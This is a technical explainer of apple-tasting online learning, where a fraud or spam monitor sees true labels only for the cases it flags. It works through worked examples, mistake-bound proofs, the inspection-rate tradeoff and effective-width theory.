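# Apple tasting: how a monitor learns when it sees labels only for the cases it flags

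## A monitor that learns the truth only about what it flags

Apple tasting is a model of online learning, the branch of machine learning theory in which a program, called the learner, makes predictions one after another and can adjust after each. Each case has a true label, 0 or 1, which the learner has to predict. In the standard form of online learning, called full information, the learner sees the true label after every prediction. In apple tasting, it sees the label only after predicting 1, so it isn't told whether a prediction of 0 was right.

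A monitor that sends suspicious cases to an inspector and lets the rest through learns the true label only for the cases it sends. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives the example of a card company that finds out promptly whether a transaction is fraudulent only if it investigates, and investigations cost money. In this setting, the monitor is the learner. Flagging a case means predicting the label 1, "violation", and sends the case to an inspection that reveals the true label. A false alarm (a false positive) is a flagged case that turns out to be harmless, and a missed violation (a false negative) is a violation that the monitor did not flag. The monitor therefore finds out about all of its false alarms but none of its missed violations.

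Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced the model in a computer science conference paper, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. In the journal version, *Apple tasting*, Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) again derived their algorithms through the standard model. They counted the standard model's two kinds of mistake separately, then worked out how the two counts translate into apple tasting. This gave them one general-purpose algorithm, and nearly optimal ones for simple families of rules such as conjunctions ("flag if the payment is foreign and the card is new").

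### One round, then four

A round has three steps.

1. A case arrives. The monitor sees its features but not its label.
2. The monitor predicts 0 or 1, and may toss a coin to decide.
3. After a prediction of 1 the true label appears. After a prediction of 0 there is no feedback.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) keep two histories of such a game. One contains every true label, and the other, the learner's, has a star in place of each label that stayed hidden. To see how they differ, suppose payments come in three sizes, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros, and the fraudulent ones are exactly those of 2,000 or more. The monitor is not given this rule. Its predictions below are arbitrary, chosen so that each possible outcome occurs once.

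| Round | Payment | Prediction | True label | Monitor's record | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | violation caught |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | ⋆ | missed violation |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | ⋆ | harmless payment let through |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | false alarm |

The monitor made two mistakes, but its record contains only the false alarm in round 4. It also let a fraud through in round 2, which the record marks with the same star as the ordinary payment in round 3. If equal payments always have equal labels, we can infer from round 4 that the earlier payment of 1,000 was harmless too. We can't tell from the record whether the payment in round 2 was a fraud. Someone computing the monitor's accuracy from this record would find one correct flag out of two and no missed frauds. The count of missed frauds would be zero only because the monitor never sees labels for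 payments it lets through.

The basic model assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake of either kind and 0 to a correct prediction, which simplifies matters by treating the inspection of a real violation as if it added no loss. Grant and Leslie also assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm, but they add a loss for the intervention that follows a correct flag, and the loss for a missed violation is at least as large as the loss for that intervention.

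### Apples, spam and the direction of the feedback

The name comes from a toy problem about apples, which different authors tell in opposite ways. In Grant and Leslie's version, the learner works in a packaging plant and inspects apples one by one. Tasting an apple shows whether it is rotten, but a bitten apple can't be sold, so the learner wants to bite only the rotten ones. Biting corresponds to flagging. A rotten apple that leaves the plant untasted also does damage, and in the version in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), the seller never observes that damage. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, a talk on the same work, Grant (2022) moved the problem to a telecoms network, where software monitors traffic data and selects which anomalies to show to an engineer. The software gets labels only for the anomalies it shows.

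*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the learner as an eater, who loses by tasting a rotten apple or throwing away a good one, so the label 1 means "good apple". The wording of Long and colleagues also suits this version better, because their learner accepts or rejects each instance and gets feedback only on what it accepts. Readers who come to these papers from monitoring can easily misread "accept", because a monitor that "accepts" a payment would ordinarily let it through. In the papers, accepting an instance reveals its label, so it corresponds to flagging.

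The usual practical example, the spam filter, runs in the eater's direction. As Raman and colleagues describe it, users often do not check the mail that the filter has classified as spam, so the filter gets labels only for mail it lets through. Their other example is recidivism prediction: if a court keeps someone in prison because a program predicts a new crime, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed one. Lending and hiring, the examples in Harris, Podimata and Wu, in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, work the same way, since a lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants. (Harris and colleagues also use the term "one-sided feedback", which means the same thing as apple-tasting feedback.)

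| | Fraud monitor | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction that reveals the label | "violation": flag and inspect | "legitimate": deliver |
| Prediction that hides the label | "harmless": let through | "spam": put away |
| Mistake that comes to light | false alarm | delivered spam |
| Mistake that stays hidden | missed violation | lost legitimate mail |

Swapping 0 and 1 turns one column into the other. Suppose a programmer codes the spam filter like the monitor, with 1 for "spam". Labels then appear after predictions of 0, whereas in apple tasting they appear after predictions of 1. To make the swap, we define y′ = 1 − y for the true label, ŷ′ = 1 − ŷ for the prediction, and h′(x) = 1 − h(x) for every rule h that the filter considers. A prediction is wrong after the swap exactly when it was wrong before, so the number of mistakes stays the same. The label now arrives exactly when ŷ′ =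 1, as in apple tasting, so the same theorems apply.

They apply to the swapped rules, though, and that can change the answer a great deal. Suppose there is an unlimited supply of accounts, and exactly one is bad. A filter that sees labels for whatever it lets through can let everything through until the bad account turns up, then block that account from then on, making only one mistake. No such strategy exists for a monitor that sees labels only for what it flags, and its expected number of mistakes in the worst case keeps growing with the number of cases. Raman and colleagues use this pair of examples (in abstract form, with numbers for accounts) to motivate their effective width, a measure that distinguishes such classes of rules. So before applying a bound from this literature to a real system, it is worth checking which of the system's two decisions produces the labels.

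### Bandit feedback and other neighbours

Bandit feedback is a different model, in which the learner always finds out whether its prediction was right, but after a wrong prediction it isn't told the right answer. With three labels, say "harmless", "doubtful" and "violation", a learner that wrongly predicted "harmless" still has two candidates left. If there are only two labels, the learner can always work out the right answer from being told whether it was correct. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988), an early and influential paper on counting a learner's mistakes, defines the standard two-label model with this kind of feedback. A monitor under apple-tasting feedback gets less information, because after predicting 0 it doesn't find out whether it was right.

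Apple tasting is still a bandit *problem* in another sense. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of the situation, chooses an action and observes only that action's payoff. Grant and Leslie note that their version of apple tasting becomes such a problem, with two actions, once the losses are on a suitable scale. Suppose every mistake has a loss of 1, and let y be 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless case. Letting a case through then has a loss of y, and flagging it has a loss of 1 − y. Subtracting y from both keeps the difference between them the same. Letting a case through now always has a loss of 0, while flagging has a loss of 1 on a harmless case and −1 on a violation. The monitor is thus choosing between a gamble with unknown odds (flagging) and a safe option that gives it no information (letting the case through).

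Both models belong to a wider family called partial monitoring. In partial monitoring, one table gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and a second table gives what the learner sees. Label-efficient prediction, where the learner requests labels separately from making its predictions, also belongs to this family.

### Mistakes, regret and the adversary

In this theory, a rule labels every possible case 0 or 1. The monitor starts with a class H of rules it considers and faces a sequence of T cases, where T is the horizon. The scoring method depends on whether H contains a perfect rule.

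In the realizable setting it does: some rule in H labels every case in the sequence correctly. The natural guarantee is then a mistake bound, a ceiling on missed violations plus false alarms that holds for the worst sequence. If the monitor tosses coins, the ceiling applies to the expected number:

$$M(T,H)=\max_{h\in H}\ \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_t\neq h(x_t)\}\right]$$

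The agnostic setting drops the perfect rule. Labels may be noisy, or the true pattern may lie outside H. No useful ceiling on the raw number of mistakes exists here, because if the labels are coin tosses every monitor gets about half of them wrong. The comparison is therefore with the best rule in H, chosen in hindsight, and the difference is the regret:

$$R(T,H)=\max_{S}\Big(\mathbb{E}[m(S)]-\min_{h\in H} m_h(S)\Big)$$

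Here S ranges over all sequences of T labelled cases, m(S) is the number of mistakes the monitor makes on S, and m_h(S) is the number rule h makes.

If the best rule gets 300 of 10,000 cases wrong and the monitor gets 420 wrong, the regret on that sequence is 120. Raman and colleagues call a class learnable when some monitor's regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, T, so its regret per case shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

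Under apple-tasting feedback, a learner can't calculate its regret as it goes, as it could with full information. Its record lacks both the violations it missed and the mistakes that the other rules would have made on the cases it let through. Confidence that the regret is small has to come from a proof about the algorithm or from labels obtained another way.

The "worst sequence" is easiest to picture as one chosen by an opponent, called the adversary. Littlestone points out that the bound requires no assumption about which cases arrive or in what order, but it can't be used to predict when the mistakes will happen. A sequence may repeat the same case a thousand times before presenting cases the learner cannot yet handle.

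An oblivious adversary chooses the whole sequence of cases and labels before the first round. It may know the monitor's algorithm but not the random choices the algorithm will make. An adaptive adversary picks each case and label after seeing the monitor's earlier predictions, like a fraudster who tries a few payments and notes which ones go through. In the realizable setting, it doesn't have to fix the true rule in advance, as long as some rule in H fits all the labels so far. The regret formula above describes an oblivious adversary, because the sequence is fixed outside the expectation. Devale and colleagues instead let each label depend on everything that came before.

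For a deterministic monitor, one that makes no random choices, the two adversaries are equally strong, because anyone who knows the algorithm can compute all its predictions and write down the adaptive attack in advance. Chase and Mehalel (2024) study such monitors in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*. Researchers have also studied milder assumptions. Helmbold and colleagues also analysed cases that arrive at random, and Grant and Leslie assume that the label is random, with a probability that depends on the case's features.

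### Version space and the Littlestone dimension

In the realizable setting, the monitor eliminates every rule that disagrees with a label it receives. The remaining rules form the version space. For the toy payments, let H contain four rules: h₁ flags everything, h₂ flags payments of 2,000 or more, h₃ flags only payments of 3,000, and h₀ flags nothing.

With full information, the label 1 on the table's payment of 3,000 eliminates h₀, the label 1 on 2,000 eliminates h₃, and the label 0 on 1,000 eliminates h₁, so only the true rule, h₂, is left after three rounds. With apple-tasting feedback, round 1 still eliminates h₀, but rounds 2 and 3 eliminate nothing, and round 4 eliminates h₁. This leaves h₂ and h₃, which differ only on payments of 2,000. If the monitor settles on h₃, it will let every such payment through, get a star instead of a label each time, and never have a reason to drop h₃.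 Grant warned in the talk that a learner that always follows its best guess can fail catastrophically if it starts from a poor estimate and then sees only data that confirm it, and here the monitor sees no data on the disputed payments.

When the learner sees every label (full information), simple algorithms make few mistakes. Littlestone describes the halving algorithm, which predicts whatever the majority of the version space predicts. The version space is the set of rules consistent with every label so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of these rules, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the initial number of rules. With the four payment rules, it makes at most two.

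The logarithm can greatly overestimate the number of mistakes. One of Littlestone's examples has a rule for each combination of n yes/no attributes, which assigns 1 to that combination and 0 to all others. With 20 attributes there are 1,048,576 rules, and the logarithm is 20. But the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, because it predicts 0 until it sees a label of 1, and that label identifies the rule.

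The exact measure comes from a mistake tree, a plan by which an adversary can force errors. For the payments it looks like this:

```
                2,000
            0 /       \ 1
          3,000       1,000
         0/   \1     0/   \1
        h₀     h₃   h₂     h₁
```

The adversary presents the payment at the top of the tree, declares the opposite of whatever label the learner predicts, then follows the declared label's branch down to the next payment. After two rounds the learner has made two mistakes, and at every end point some rule in H fits both declared labels, so the adversary has stayed within the realizable setting. The Littlestone dimension L(H) is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. Here it is 2, since a third level would need eight rules. With seven payment sizes there would be eight threshold rules and a tree of depth 3. If payments could take infinitely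 many sizes, there would be no deepest tree and L(H) would be infinite.

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most L(H) mistakes, and the adversary's tree shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. When a case arrives, the algorithm splits the version space into the rules that assign it 0 and the rules that assign it 1, then predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the version space has dimension k, the two parts cannot both have dimension k, because joining their two trees under the current case would give a complete tree of depth k + 1. So whenever the algorithm is wrong, the part that survives has a dimension below k. The dimension starts at L(H) and falls by at least one with each mistake, which gives the bound.

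This argument depends on the label arriving after a wrong 0. In Littlestone's example of a million rules, nearly all the rules assign 0 to any given case, so the halving algorithm and the Standard Optimal Algorithm both predict 0. With apple-tasting feedback, no label arrives after that prediction, so the version space doesn't change and the next prediction is 0 again. If an adversary presents the one violating case T times, both algorithms miss it T times, whereas with full information they would make a single mistake. To do better, the monitor has to flag some cases even when its best guess is that they are harmless. The simplest way is to flag them at random with a small probability p, called the inspection rate.

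## Random inspection and the square-root mistake bound

Take again the unlimited supply of accounts, exactly one of which is fraudulent. Call that account a, and suppose that every payment comes from it. A monitor that treats each account as harmless until a label shows otherwise misses all T payments, just as the halving algorithm would, and its record consists of T stars. If a different account were the fraudulent one, the monitor would have the same record for these payments but would have made no mistakes. So its record never gives it grounds to flag a payment, however long it runs.

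Flagging every account the first time it appears would catch account a immediately, but it would raise T false alarms on a sequence in which T honest accounts make one payment each. With an unlimited supply of accounts, a monitor that flags every new account and one that flags none can both be wrong every time.

### The conversion algorithm

Long and colleagues developed a compromise between these extremes that works with any suitable deterministic learner designed for full information. Their algorithm runs such a learner, called the base learner, and flags every case it flags. The algorithm also randomly inspects some of the cases the base learner considers harmless.

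The base learner must miss at most M− violations and raise at most M+ false alarms on any sequence that some rule in H labels correctly, provided it sees every label. For the accounts, we can use a learner that starts by treating every account as harmless. It has M− = 1 because one miss identifies a, and M+ = 0 because it never flags any other account.

In the form that Raman and colleagues give, the algorithm sets the inspection rate to p = √(M−/T) and then repeats these steps:

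1. A case arrives, and the monitor asks the base learner for a prediction.
2. If the base learner predicts 1, the monitor flags the case. If the base learner predicts 0, the monitor flags the case anyway with probability p, using a fresh random draw, and otherwise lets it through.
3. If the monitor flagged the case, it passes the case and its true label to the base learner, which updates as usual. If it let the case through, it leaves the base learner exactly as it was.

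The monitor skips the update for cases it lets through, even though most of them are probably harmless, because one wrong label can eliminate the true rule. Suppose the true rule is "flag a", and the monitor lets a payment from a through and records it as harmless. The base learner then eliminates "flag a". When a later inspection shows that a is fraudulent, no remaining rule fits the labels.

The guarantees still hold when the base learner skips updates on unflagged cases. It then learns only from the flagged cases, which depend on the random draws. The rule that labels the whole sequence correctly also labels this shorter sequence correctly, and the guarantees cover every sequence the rule labels correctly. So whatever the draws, the base learner wrongly predicts 0 on at most M− of the flagged cases and wrongly predicts 1 on at most M+ of them.

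### Proof of the bound

The theorem is that this monitor makes at most M+ + 2√(T·M−) mistakes in expectation, for any sequence in the realizable setting. The proof sorts the rounds by the base learner's prediction, the monitor's decision and the true label. Four combinations matter:

| Base learner | Monitor | True label | What happened | Ceiling on expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | false alarm from the base learner | M+ |
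| 0 | 1 | 0 | needless inspection | pT |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | missed violation | M−(1/p − 1) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | detection (not a mistake) | M− |

Whenever the base learner raises a false alarm, the monitor gives it the true label, so the guarantee M+ applies directly to these mistakes.

A needless inspection is a false alarm caused by the random draw. There are at most T draws, and each leads to an inspection with probability p, so the expected number of needless inspections is at most pT.

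For the missed violations, look only at the rounds in which a violation arrives and the base learner calls it harmless. In each of these the monitor detects the violation with probability p and misses it with probability 1 − p. Let E be the expected number of misses before the next detection. With probability 1 − p the monitor adds one miss and is back where it started, so

$$E=(1-p)(1+E),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E=\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac1p-1.$$

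This is the mean of a geometric waiting time, like the expected number of throws of a die before the first six. Each detection shows the base learner a violation that it had called harmless, and its guarantee allows at most M− of those. After M− detections it never calls a violation harmless again, so the monitor, which follows all its flags, misses no more violations. The whole sequence therefore contains at most M− waits, with 1/p − 1 expected misses in each, or fewer if the sequence ends during a wait.

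Adding up the three kinds of mistake gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}]\;\le\; M_+ + pT + M_-\left(\frac1p-1\right).$$

With p = √(M−/T), both pT and M−/p equal √(T·M−), and the total is M+ + 2√(T·M−) − M−. Dropping the last term gives the theorem. (If M− is as large as T, the bound is larger than T and every monitor satisfies it.)

Halving p halves the ceiling on needless inspections but roughly doubles the length of each wait, so the choice of p has to balance the two. Because pT and M−/p are positive and their product is T·M− for every p, their sum is smallest when they are equal.

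The argument also holds if the adversary chooses each case after seeing what happened on the earlier ones, as long as it fixes the case and its label before the monitor makes its random draw for that case.

### Ten thousand payments

With T = 10,000 and the base learner for the accounts (M− = 1, M+ = 0), the inspection rate is √(1/10,000), or 1%. In expectation, the monitor makes at most 100 needless inspections and misses at most 99 payments from account a. That is at most 199 expected mistakes, compared with 10,000 for either of the two extreme monitors on its worst sequence.

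Other inspection rates give these ceilings:

| Inspection rate p | Needless inspections | Missed violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 1,009 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 199 | 249 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 2% | 200 | 49 | 249 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 1,009 |

The inspection rate only needs to be roughly right. Using twice or half the best rate raises the sum pT + M−/p by about a quarter, but a rate ten times too high or too low makes it about five times as large. In general, multiplying the best rate by λ multiplies the sum by (λ + 1/λ)/2.

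A payment can't be both a needless inspection and a missed fraud, but an adversary can get close to both ceilings in one sequence, so the total of 199 doesn't double-count. Suppose the first 9,542 payments come from honest accounts and the last 458 all come from a. The monitor makes about 95 needless inspections on the honest payments, then misses about 98 payments from a, for a total of about 193. Once it has found a, it has identified the true rule and could stop inspecting at random, though the algorithm above doesn't. Stopping wouldn't reduce the mistakes on this sequence, because the honest payments come first.

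### How long the first detection takes

The 99 misses are an average, and the actual number varies a lot. The probability that the monitor misses the first k violations of the same kind is (1 − p)^k. At an inspection rate of 1%, it has about an even chance of catching at least one of the first 69 violations, but a 5% chance of missing the first 298 and a 1% chance of missing the first 459. To catch at least one with probability 1 − δ, the monitor needs about ln(1/δ)/p violations.

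These waits count only violations, and there may be many harmless cases in between. If only one payment in a hundred comes from a, the monitor needs 100 payments from a on average to detect it, or 10,000 payments overall. A sequence of 10,000 payments would include about 100 from a, and the monitor would have roughly a 37% chance of catching none of them. The mistake bound still holds because there are only about 100 violations to miss, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will ever discover a.

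A longer horizon also delays the first catch. With T = 1,000,000, the algorithm inspects at a rate of 0.1%, and the ceilings become 1,000 needless inspections and 999 misses. The ceiling on the share of cases the monitor gets wrong drops from about 2% to about 0.2%, which is why this counts as successful learning in the theory. But the monitor lets through ten times as many fraudulent payments, on average, before it catches the first one. If early misses do more damage than late ones, minimising the total number of mistakes is the wrong objective.

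### Choosing the base learner

The bound adds the base learner's guarantee M+ directly, but multiplies its guarantee M− by T under the square root. When T is large, it can therefore be worth accepting quite a few extra false alarms from the base learner to avoid a single miss.

For example, suppose that there are N accounts in total and at most nine are fraudulent. A base learner that assumes each account is harmless has M− = 9 and M+ = 0. For T = 10,000 this gives an inspection rate of 3% and a ceiling of 591 mistakes. A base learner that flags every account on its first appearance has M− = 0 and M+ = N, so the inspection rate is zero and the ceiling is N. With 200 accounts we'd choose to flag each one once, and with 5,000 accounts we'd choose random inspection. (Some classes of rules never need random inspection, and the next section describes which ones.)

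Helmbold and colleagues developed a full-information strategy for trading off the two kinds of mistake and showed that it is in one sense optimal, including the constants. They use it to get good apple-tasting algorithms for particular families of rules. The Standard Optimal Algorithm can serve as the base learner without such tuning. It makes at most L(H) mistakes in total, so neither M− nor M+ needs to exceed L(H), and the bound is L(H) + 2√(T·L(H)). For a class with Littlestone dimension 4 and 10,000 cases, the bound is 404 mistakes, compared with 4 for the same algorithm with full information.

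### Why no cleverer scheme escapes the square root

A monitor could inspect busy accounts more often, or vary its inspection rate with the time since its last detection. It could also avoid randomness by letting through a fixed number of payments from each account before inspecting one. None of these strategies can improve on the √T growth rate in general.

Long and colleagues proved this by running the conversion in the opposite direction. They turned an arbitrary apple-tasting learner into a deterministic full-information learner, so that an apple-tasting learner with too few mistakes would produce a full-information learner that cannot exist. Suppose an adversary can force every deterministic full-information learner to make at least K+ false alarms or at least K− missed violations. Then for every apple-tasting learner, randomized or not, there is a sequence on which its expected number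 of mistakes is at least

$$\frac12\min\left\{\frac12\sqrt{T K_-},\;K_+\right\}.$$

In the accounts example, the adversary keeps presenting new accounts. If the learner flags an account, the adversary declares it honest, and if the learner lets it through, the adversary declares it fraudulent. The learner must either miss one fraudulent account or keep raising false alarms for as long as the adversary likes. So K− = 1 and K+ can be as large as we want, which gives a lower bound of √T/4. For 10,000 payments, the lower bound is 25 mistakes and the upper bound is 199.

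Raman and colleagues prove a lower bound more directly by constructing a bad sequence, which also gives a better bound for the accounts. The adversary knows the monitor's algorithm but can't predict its random draws. It plans a block of 100 payments from one new account and calculates the probability that the monitor flags at least one of them.

- If this probability is at least ½, the adversary makes the account honest. The monitor raises at least half a false alarm in expectation, and the adversary moves on to another new account.
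- If the probability is below ½, the adversary makes the account fraudulent. The monitor then misses all 100 payments with probability greater than ½, which comes to more than 50 expected misses.

If every block fits the first description, the 100 blocks covering the 10,000 payments produce at least 50 expected false alarms. Otherwise, a single block produces more than 50 misses. The monitor therefore makes at least 50 mistakes in expectation in either case, so the best possible guarantee is between 50 and 199. For a general horizon T, each block contains about √T payments, and the lower bound is about √T/2.

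The construction works because the monitor gets no information about an account until it flags one of that account's payments. Until then it behaves the same way whether the account is honest or fraudulent, so it can't save its inspections for the fraudulent ones. An adversary would gain nothing by repeating a case to a sensible full-information learner, which knows the answer after seeing the case once. Devale and colleagues point out that repetition can help the adversary under apple-tasting feedback, and that the learner can benefit in turn from treating copies of the same case differently, as random inspection does.

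The factor M− under the square root is also unavoidable. If up to k accounts may be fraudulent, the adversary can use shorter blocks of about √(T/k) payments and declare up to k blocks fraudulent. The same calculation gives about ½√(kT) mistakes, and the conversion algorithm makes at most 2√(kT).

The lower bound of Long and colleagues is a minimum because some problems allow a strategy that makes fewer mistakes than random inspection. With only 200 accounts, a monitor can flag each one once and raise at most 200 false alarms, however large T becomes. The square root applies when there are so many unfamiliar cases that flagging each one once would cause more mistakes than random inspection.

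### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far every mistake has had the same cost, which is rarely true of fraud. Let a missed violation cost c₁ and a false alarm cost c₂. The following calculation comes directly from the proof above and is not a theorem from one of the papers.

The proof bounds each kind of mistake separately, so we can attach the costs term by term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\;\le\; c_2M_+ + c_2\,pT + c_1M_-\left(\frac1p-1\right).$$

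Differentiating with respect to p and setting the result to zero gives c₂T = c₁M−/p². The best inspection rate and the resulting bound are therefore

$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_1M_-}{c_2T}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\;\le\; c_2M_+ + 2\sqrt{c_1c_2\,M_-T}.$$

If c₁M− is greater than c₂T, the formula gives a rate above 1, and the monitor should flag everything.

Suppose a missed fraud costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, with T = 10,000, M− = 1 and M+ = 0 as before. The best inspection rate rises from 1% to 10%. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the upper bound is 1,000 for needless inspections plus 900 for the nine expected misses, or 1,900 in total. At the old rate of 1%, the bound would be 100 + 9,900 = 10,000, which is no better than flagging every payment.

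Because of the square root, making each miss count 100 times as much raises the inspection rate only tenfold. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in estimating c₁/c₂. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of four, the inspection rate is wrong by a factor of two, and the part of the bound that depends on p rises by about a quarter.

If inspections cost money even when they find a violation, the bound leaves out part of the cost. It still covers the random inspections, because pT is a ceiling on all of them, including those that find a violation. But it has no term for the cost of inspecting cases that the base learner correctly flags, and there will be a great many of these if violations are common.

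Giving misses and false alarms unequal weights also changes which base learner to use. In the example with at most nine fraudulent accounts, flagging each account once was better than random inspection when there were fewer than about 590 accounts. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, random inspection has a ceiling of 5,100, so flagging each account once is better up to about 5,100 accounts. *On-Line Learning with Linear Loss Constraints* (Littlestone and Long, 1993) gives an optimal general-purpose algorithm for full-information learners whose misses and false alarms must satisfy a given constraint, for instance that ten times the number of misses plus the number of false alarms may not exceed 100.

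### When the number of cases is unknown

The inspection rate √(M−/T) depends on the horizon T, the total number of cases, which is usually unknown while a monitor is in operation. The standard solution is the doubling trick. The monitor starts with a small estimate of T and uses it to set the inspection rate. When the number of cases exceeds the estimate, the monitor doubles the estimate and restarts from scratch.

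The phases then last 1, 2, 4, 8 cases and so on, and the bound for each phase grows with the square root of its length. Each square root is √2 times the one before, so the last few make up most of their sum, which is less than 3.42√T. Not knowing T therefore raises the term 2√(T·M−) to at most 6.84√(T·M−), which still grows like √T. The bound may also include M+ again for each phase, because the monitor restarts the base learner, and 10,000 cases take 14 phases.

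In the realizable setting there's no need to throw away what the base learner has learned, and a small change to the proof gives a better constant. Let the monitor keep the same base learner throughout and inspect in round t at the rate

$$p_t=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{M_-}{t}}\right\}.$$

The expected number of needless inspections is at most the sum of these rates, which is at most 2√(T·M−). The rate never falls below its final value of √(M−/T), so the expected number of misses during each wait for a detection is still at most √(T/M−) − 1, as it was when the monitor knew T. There are still at most M− waits, so the total is at most M+ + 3√(T·M−). For the 10,000 payments, the ceiling rises from 199 to 299.

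The falling inspection rate is a drawback if new kinds of violation can start late. If a fraudulent account makes its first payment in round 1,000,000, the inspection rate is only 0.1%, so the monitor will let through about a thousand of the account's payments, on average, before catching one.

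## Which rules are cheap to learn and which are not

Suppose again that the supply of accounts is unlimited. Each rule in one class labels exactly one account fraudulent, and each rule in another labels exactly one account honest. Both classes have Littlestone dimension 1, so with full information the best monitor makes at most one mistake on either. Under apple-tasting feedback, it makes between about √T/2 and 2√T mistakes on the worst sequence for the class with one fraudulent account. It still makes at most one mistake on the class with one honest account, because it can flag every account until it finds the honest one.

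The Littlestone dimension can't separate these classes, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout a mistake tree leaves its depth unchanged. Raman and colleagues therefore used trees that treat the two labels differently. From these trees they defined the effective width W(H), a whole number or infinity, which determines how the best possible expected number of mistakes grows in the realizable setting:

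- If W(H) = 1, it stays below a fixed ceiling, however long the sequence.
- If W(H) is 2 or more but finite, it grows like √T.
- If W(H) is infinite, it grows like T.

No class has a rate in between, such as log T or T^(3/4). With full information, the only possible rates are constant and order T. Apple-tasting feedback therefore never makes a learnable class unlearnable, but it does lead to many more mistakes on some learnable classes. Chase and Mehalel found the same three groups when the best rule makes a few mistakes, whereas Devale and colleagues found four possible rates for a learner that chooses the order of the cases.

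### Apple trees

An apple tree is a mistake tree with some of its paths cut short. It has a depth d and a width w, and a path ends after d cases or at its w-th label of 1, whichever comes first. As before, for every path, H must contain a rule that fits all the labels along it.

A tree of width 1 is a line of cases with an exit at each one. For the four payment rules from the toy example, the line can run 1,000, 2,000, 3,000. If the adversary declares the payment of 1,000 a violation (label 1), the path ends at the rule that flags everything. If it declares that payment harmless, the path continues to the payment of 2,000, which also has an exit for label 1, and then to the payment of 3,000. This tree has depth 3, although the deepest complete tree for the same rules has depth 2. The line can be deeper because each end of a tree needs its own rule, and the line has only four ends, while a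 complete tree of depth 3 would have eight.

In a tree of width 2, a path stops at its second label of 1. Below the top case, the branch for 0 leads to another tree of width 2, and the branch for 1 leads to a tree of width 1, both one level shallower. At depth 3, the tree is almost complete. Only the path that starts 1, 1 stops early, after two cases, so the tree has seven ends instead of eight. At depth 44, a tree of width 2 has 991 ends, compared with about 18 trillion for a complete tree.

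The dimension AL_w(H), short for "apple Littlestone", is the depth of the deepest apple tree of width w that the rules in H can fill. It is infinite if there is no deepest tree. Wider trees need more rules, so AL_w(H) never rises as w grows, and from w = L(H) + 1 onwards it equals L(H). The effective width W(H) is the smallest w for which AL_w(H) is finite, so it is at most L(H) + 1.

Against a deterministic learner with full information, an adversary can walk down a tree of width w and depth d and force either w missed violations or d mistakes in total. If trees of width w exist at every depth, a learner that guarantees fewer than w misses can't also bound its false alarms. So W(H) − 1 is the smallest number of misses a learner can allow and still bound its false alarms.

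For the class with one fraudulent account, the adversary can line up any number of accounts, since all of them could be honest and any one could be fraudulent. AL₁ is therefore infinite. A tree of width 2 and depth 2 would need a rule with two fraudulent accounts, which the class doesn't contain, so AL₂ = 1 and W = 2. For the class with one honest account, the adversary can't line up even two accounts, because the rule at the end of the line would have to call both honest. So AL₁ = 1 and W = 1.

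### An upper bound for every width

For any w with AL_w(H) finite, some monitor satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}]\;\le\; AL_w(H)+2\sqrt{(w-1)\,T}.$$

The bound comes from random inspection, with a base learner that misses at most w − 1 violations and raises at most AL_w(H) false alarms when it sees every label. Raman and colleagues constructed this base learner by modifying the Standard Optimal Algorithm. It keeps the version space V and an allowance, which starts at w. If all surviving rules agree on a case, the learner predicts what they predict. Otherwise it does the following:

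1. It splits V into V₀, the rules that call the case harmless, and V₁, the rules that call it a violation.
2. It flags the case if AL_w(V₀) is smaller than AL_w(V), and otherwise predicts "harmless".
3. It keeps whichever part matches the true label. If it has just missed a violation, it lowers w by 1.

Each false alarm lowers AL_w(V) by at least one, because the learner flags only when AL_w(V₀) is smaller than AL_w(V), and a false alarm reduces V to V₀. To bound the number of false alarms, we also need to check whether other rounds can raise AL_w(V). Correct predictions can't, because they never add rules to V, but a miss might, because it lowers w and narrower trees can be deeper.

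Suppose AL_w(V) = d before a miss and the number is larger than d afterwards. Then V₁ can fill a tree of width w − 1 and depth d. The learner predicted "harmless", so V₀ can fill a tree of width w and depth d. Joining the two trees under the current case gives a tree of width w and depth d + 1 for V, which contradicts AL_w(V) = d. So the number never rises, and the learner raises at most AL_w(H) false alarms in total.

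After w − 1 misses the allowance is 1. Suppose the learner now predicts "harmless" although some surviving rule g would flag the case. By step 2, V₀ can fill a line as long as the longest one for V. Putting the current case at the front of that line, with g at its exit, would make a line for V longer than its longest, a contradiction. So from this point the learner flags every case that any surviving rule would flag, and it can't miss another violation.

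The monitor's designer can choose w. A larger w usually means fewer false alarms from the base learner, but it also raises the rate of random inspections, √((w − 1)/T). Setting w = L(H) + 1 gives the bound L(H) + 2√(T·L(H)), the same as for the unmodified Standard Optimal Algorithm.

### Flagging whenever any surviving rule would flag

When w = 1, the square-root term and the random inspection both disappear. The monitor lets a case through only if every surviving rule classifies it as harmless. Otherwise it flags the case and uses the label to eliminate the rules that misclassified it.

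This monitor never misses a violation. No label contradicts the true rule, so the monitor never discards it. The true rule flags every violation, so the monitor does too.

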